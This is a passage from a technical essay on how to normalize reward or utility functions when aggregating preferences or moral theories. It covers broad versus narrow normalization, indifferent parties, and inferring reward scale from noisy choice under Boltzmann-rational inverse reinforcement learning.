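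Stakes can count only if one sets the scale across many decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this broad version to the narrow one, which rescales for each decision. They prove that any narrow rule can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Using the broad version requires knowing how each theory rates the whole range of decisions one might face, which hardly anyone does. They accept this because they want a standard of correctness, not a usable procedure. Intermediate versions have their own problems. One, proposed in the discussion of *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), rescales utilities separately for each value of an unknown fact. This gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and the result differs from rescaling once.

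### Indifferent and nearly indifferent parties

A party that rates all options equally has size zero under every rule, so normalizing its reward function gives 0/0. This is easy to handle when the rewards are summed. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave the function unchanged, Armstrong excludes it, and Ecoffet and Lehman add $10^{-6}$ to the variance before taking the square root. Under all three methods, the party has no effect on the choice.

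A party that cares only slightly is the harder case, because it still gets full weight and can outvote a party with much more to lose. Supporters of equal say accept this on principle. Broad normalization reduces the problem by letting a theory's normalized stakes be small in one decision if they are larger in others, but a theory with low stakes in every decision still gets a full share.

### Taking the scale from behavior

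All of these rules assume that the scale carries no information. For rewards inferred from choices, that depends on the model of choice. Boltzmann rationality, the softmax model of noisy choice from earlier, makes the odds depend on the scale. If the temperature $\tau$ measures the noise, then

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{Q(a) - Q(b)}{\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is known, we can recover the size of each gap, as well as its sign, from the odds. Economists derive the same formula in discrete-choice models by assuming that the person adds a random shock, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, to the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

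With $\tau = 1$, the first user picks the first action 94.8% of the time and each of the others 1.7% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are (−0.05, −4.05, −4.05, −4.05), and subtracting their mean gives $(3, -1, -1, -1)$, which is $S$ at its original scale. The second user picks the third or fourth action 88% of the time if their reward is $G$, 55% if it is $0.1G$ and 99.8% if it is $3G$. Adding the two users' rewards without normalizing them favors the first action if the second user's reward is $G$ or $0.1G$, and the third and fourth if it is $3G$. Dividing each reward by its norm gives all three versions of the second user the same weight, which discards a difference in strength of preference that is visible in the choice probabilities.

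Recent papers on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring rewards from behavior), including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), use "normalization" for the anchor-policy constraints described earlier. These constraints set the level, meaning which member of a family of shaped rewards to report. Anchoring the first action of $S$ at zero leaves the gaps between actions unchanged but doubles the L2 norm from 3.46 to 6.93, so dividing by this norm afterwards would halve the first user's influence.

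Comparing policies doesn't require fixing the level if the environment and discount factor stay the same. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward then gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. If the environment or discount factor changes, shaping terms that previously had no effect on the ordering of policies can affect it, so the choice of level matters.

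The scale is set in a separate step. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the size of the reward and the temperature cannot be separated using choices alone, so they set $\tau = 1$ and express rewards in units of the temperature. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does the same for the environment where the expert acted, and gives the new environment's temperature relative to that one. For a single person, setting $\tau = 1$ is only a choice of units.

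Treating two people's choices as equally noisy is a substantive assumption, because someone with three times the reward and three times the noise makes exactly the same choices. If the second user chooses the third or fourth action 88% of the time but is three times as noisy as the first, their reward is $3G$, and the best compromise is no longer the first action. We can't detect this difference from their choices, because any policy that gives every action some chance fits the softmax model perfectly for some reward. Someone who chooses carelessly therefore appears to have weak preferences, and someone who always makes the same choice appears to have an infinitely strong one. Choices with known stakes, such as sums of money, would let us measure each person's noise in dollars, but we would then have to decide whether a dollar is worth the same to both.

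The idea of using discrimination as a unit goes back much further, to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Francis Edgeworth, who proposed counting just-noticeable increments of pleasure. Karni and Weymark contrast his proposal with their own measure. On Edgeworth's scale, a person who can distinguish more levels between their worst and best outcomes has a larger range and counts for more. Relative utilitarianism rules this out by design. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord allow for both positions, since someone who knew the true scales might still shrink the utilities of a person whose preferences were strong enough to decide everything. The scales of moral theories can't be measured from behavior, because theories don't make choices.
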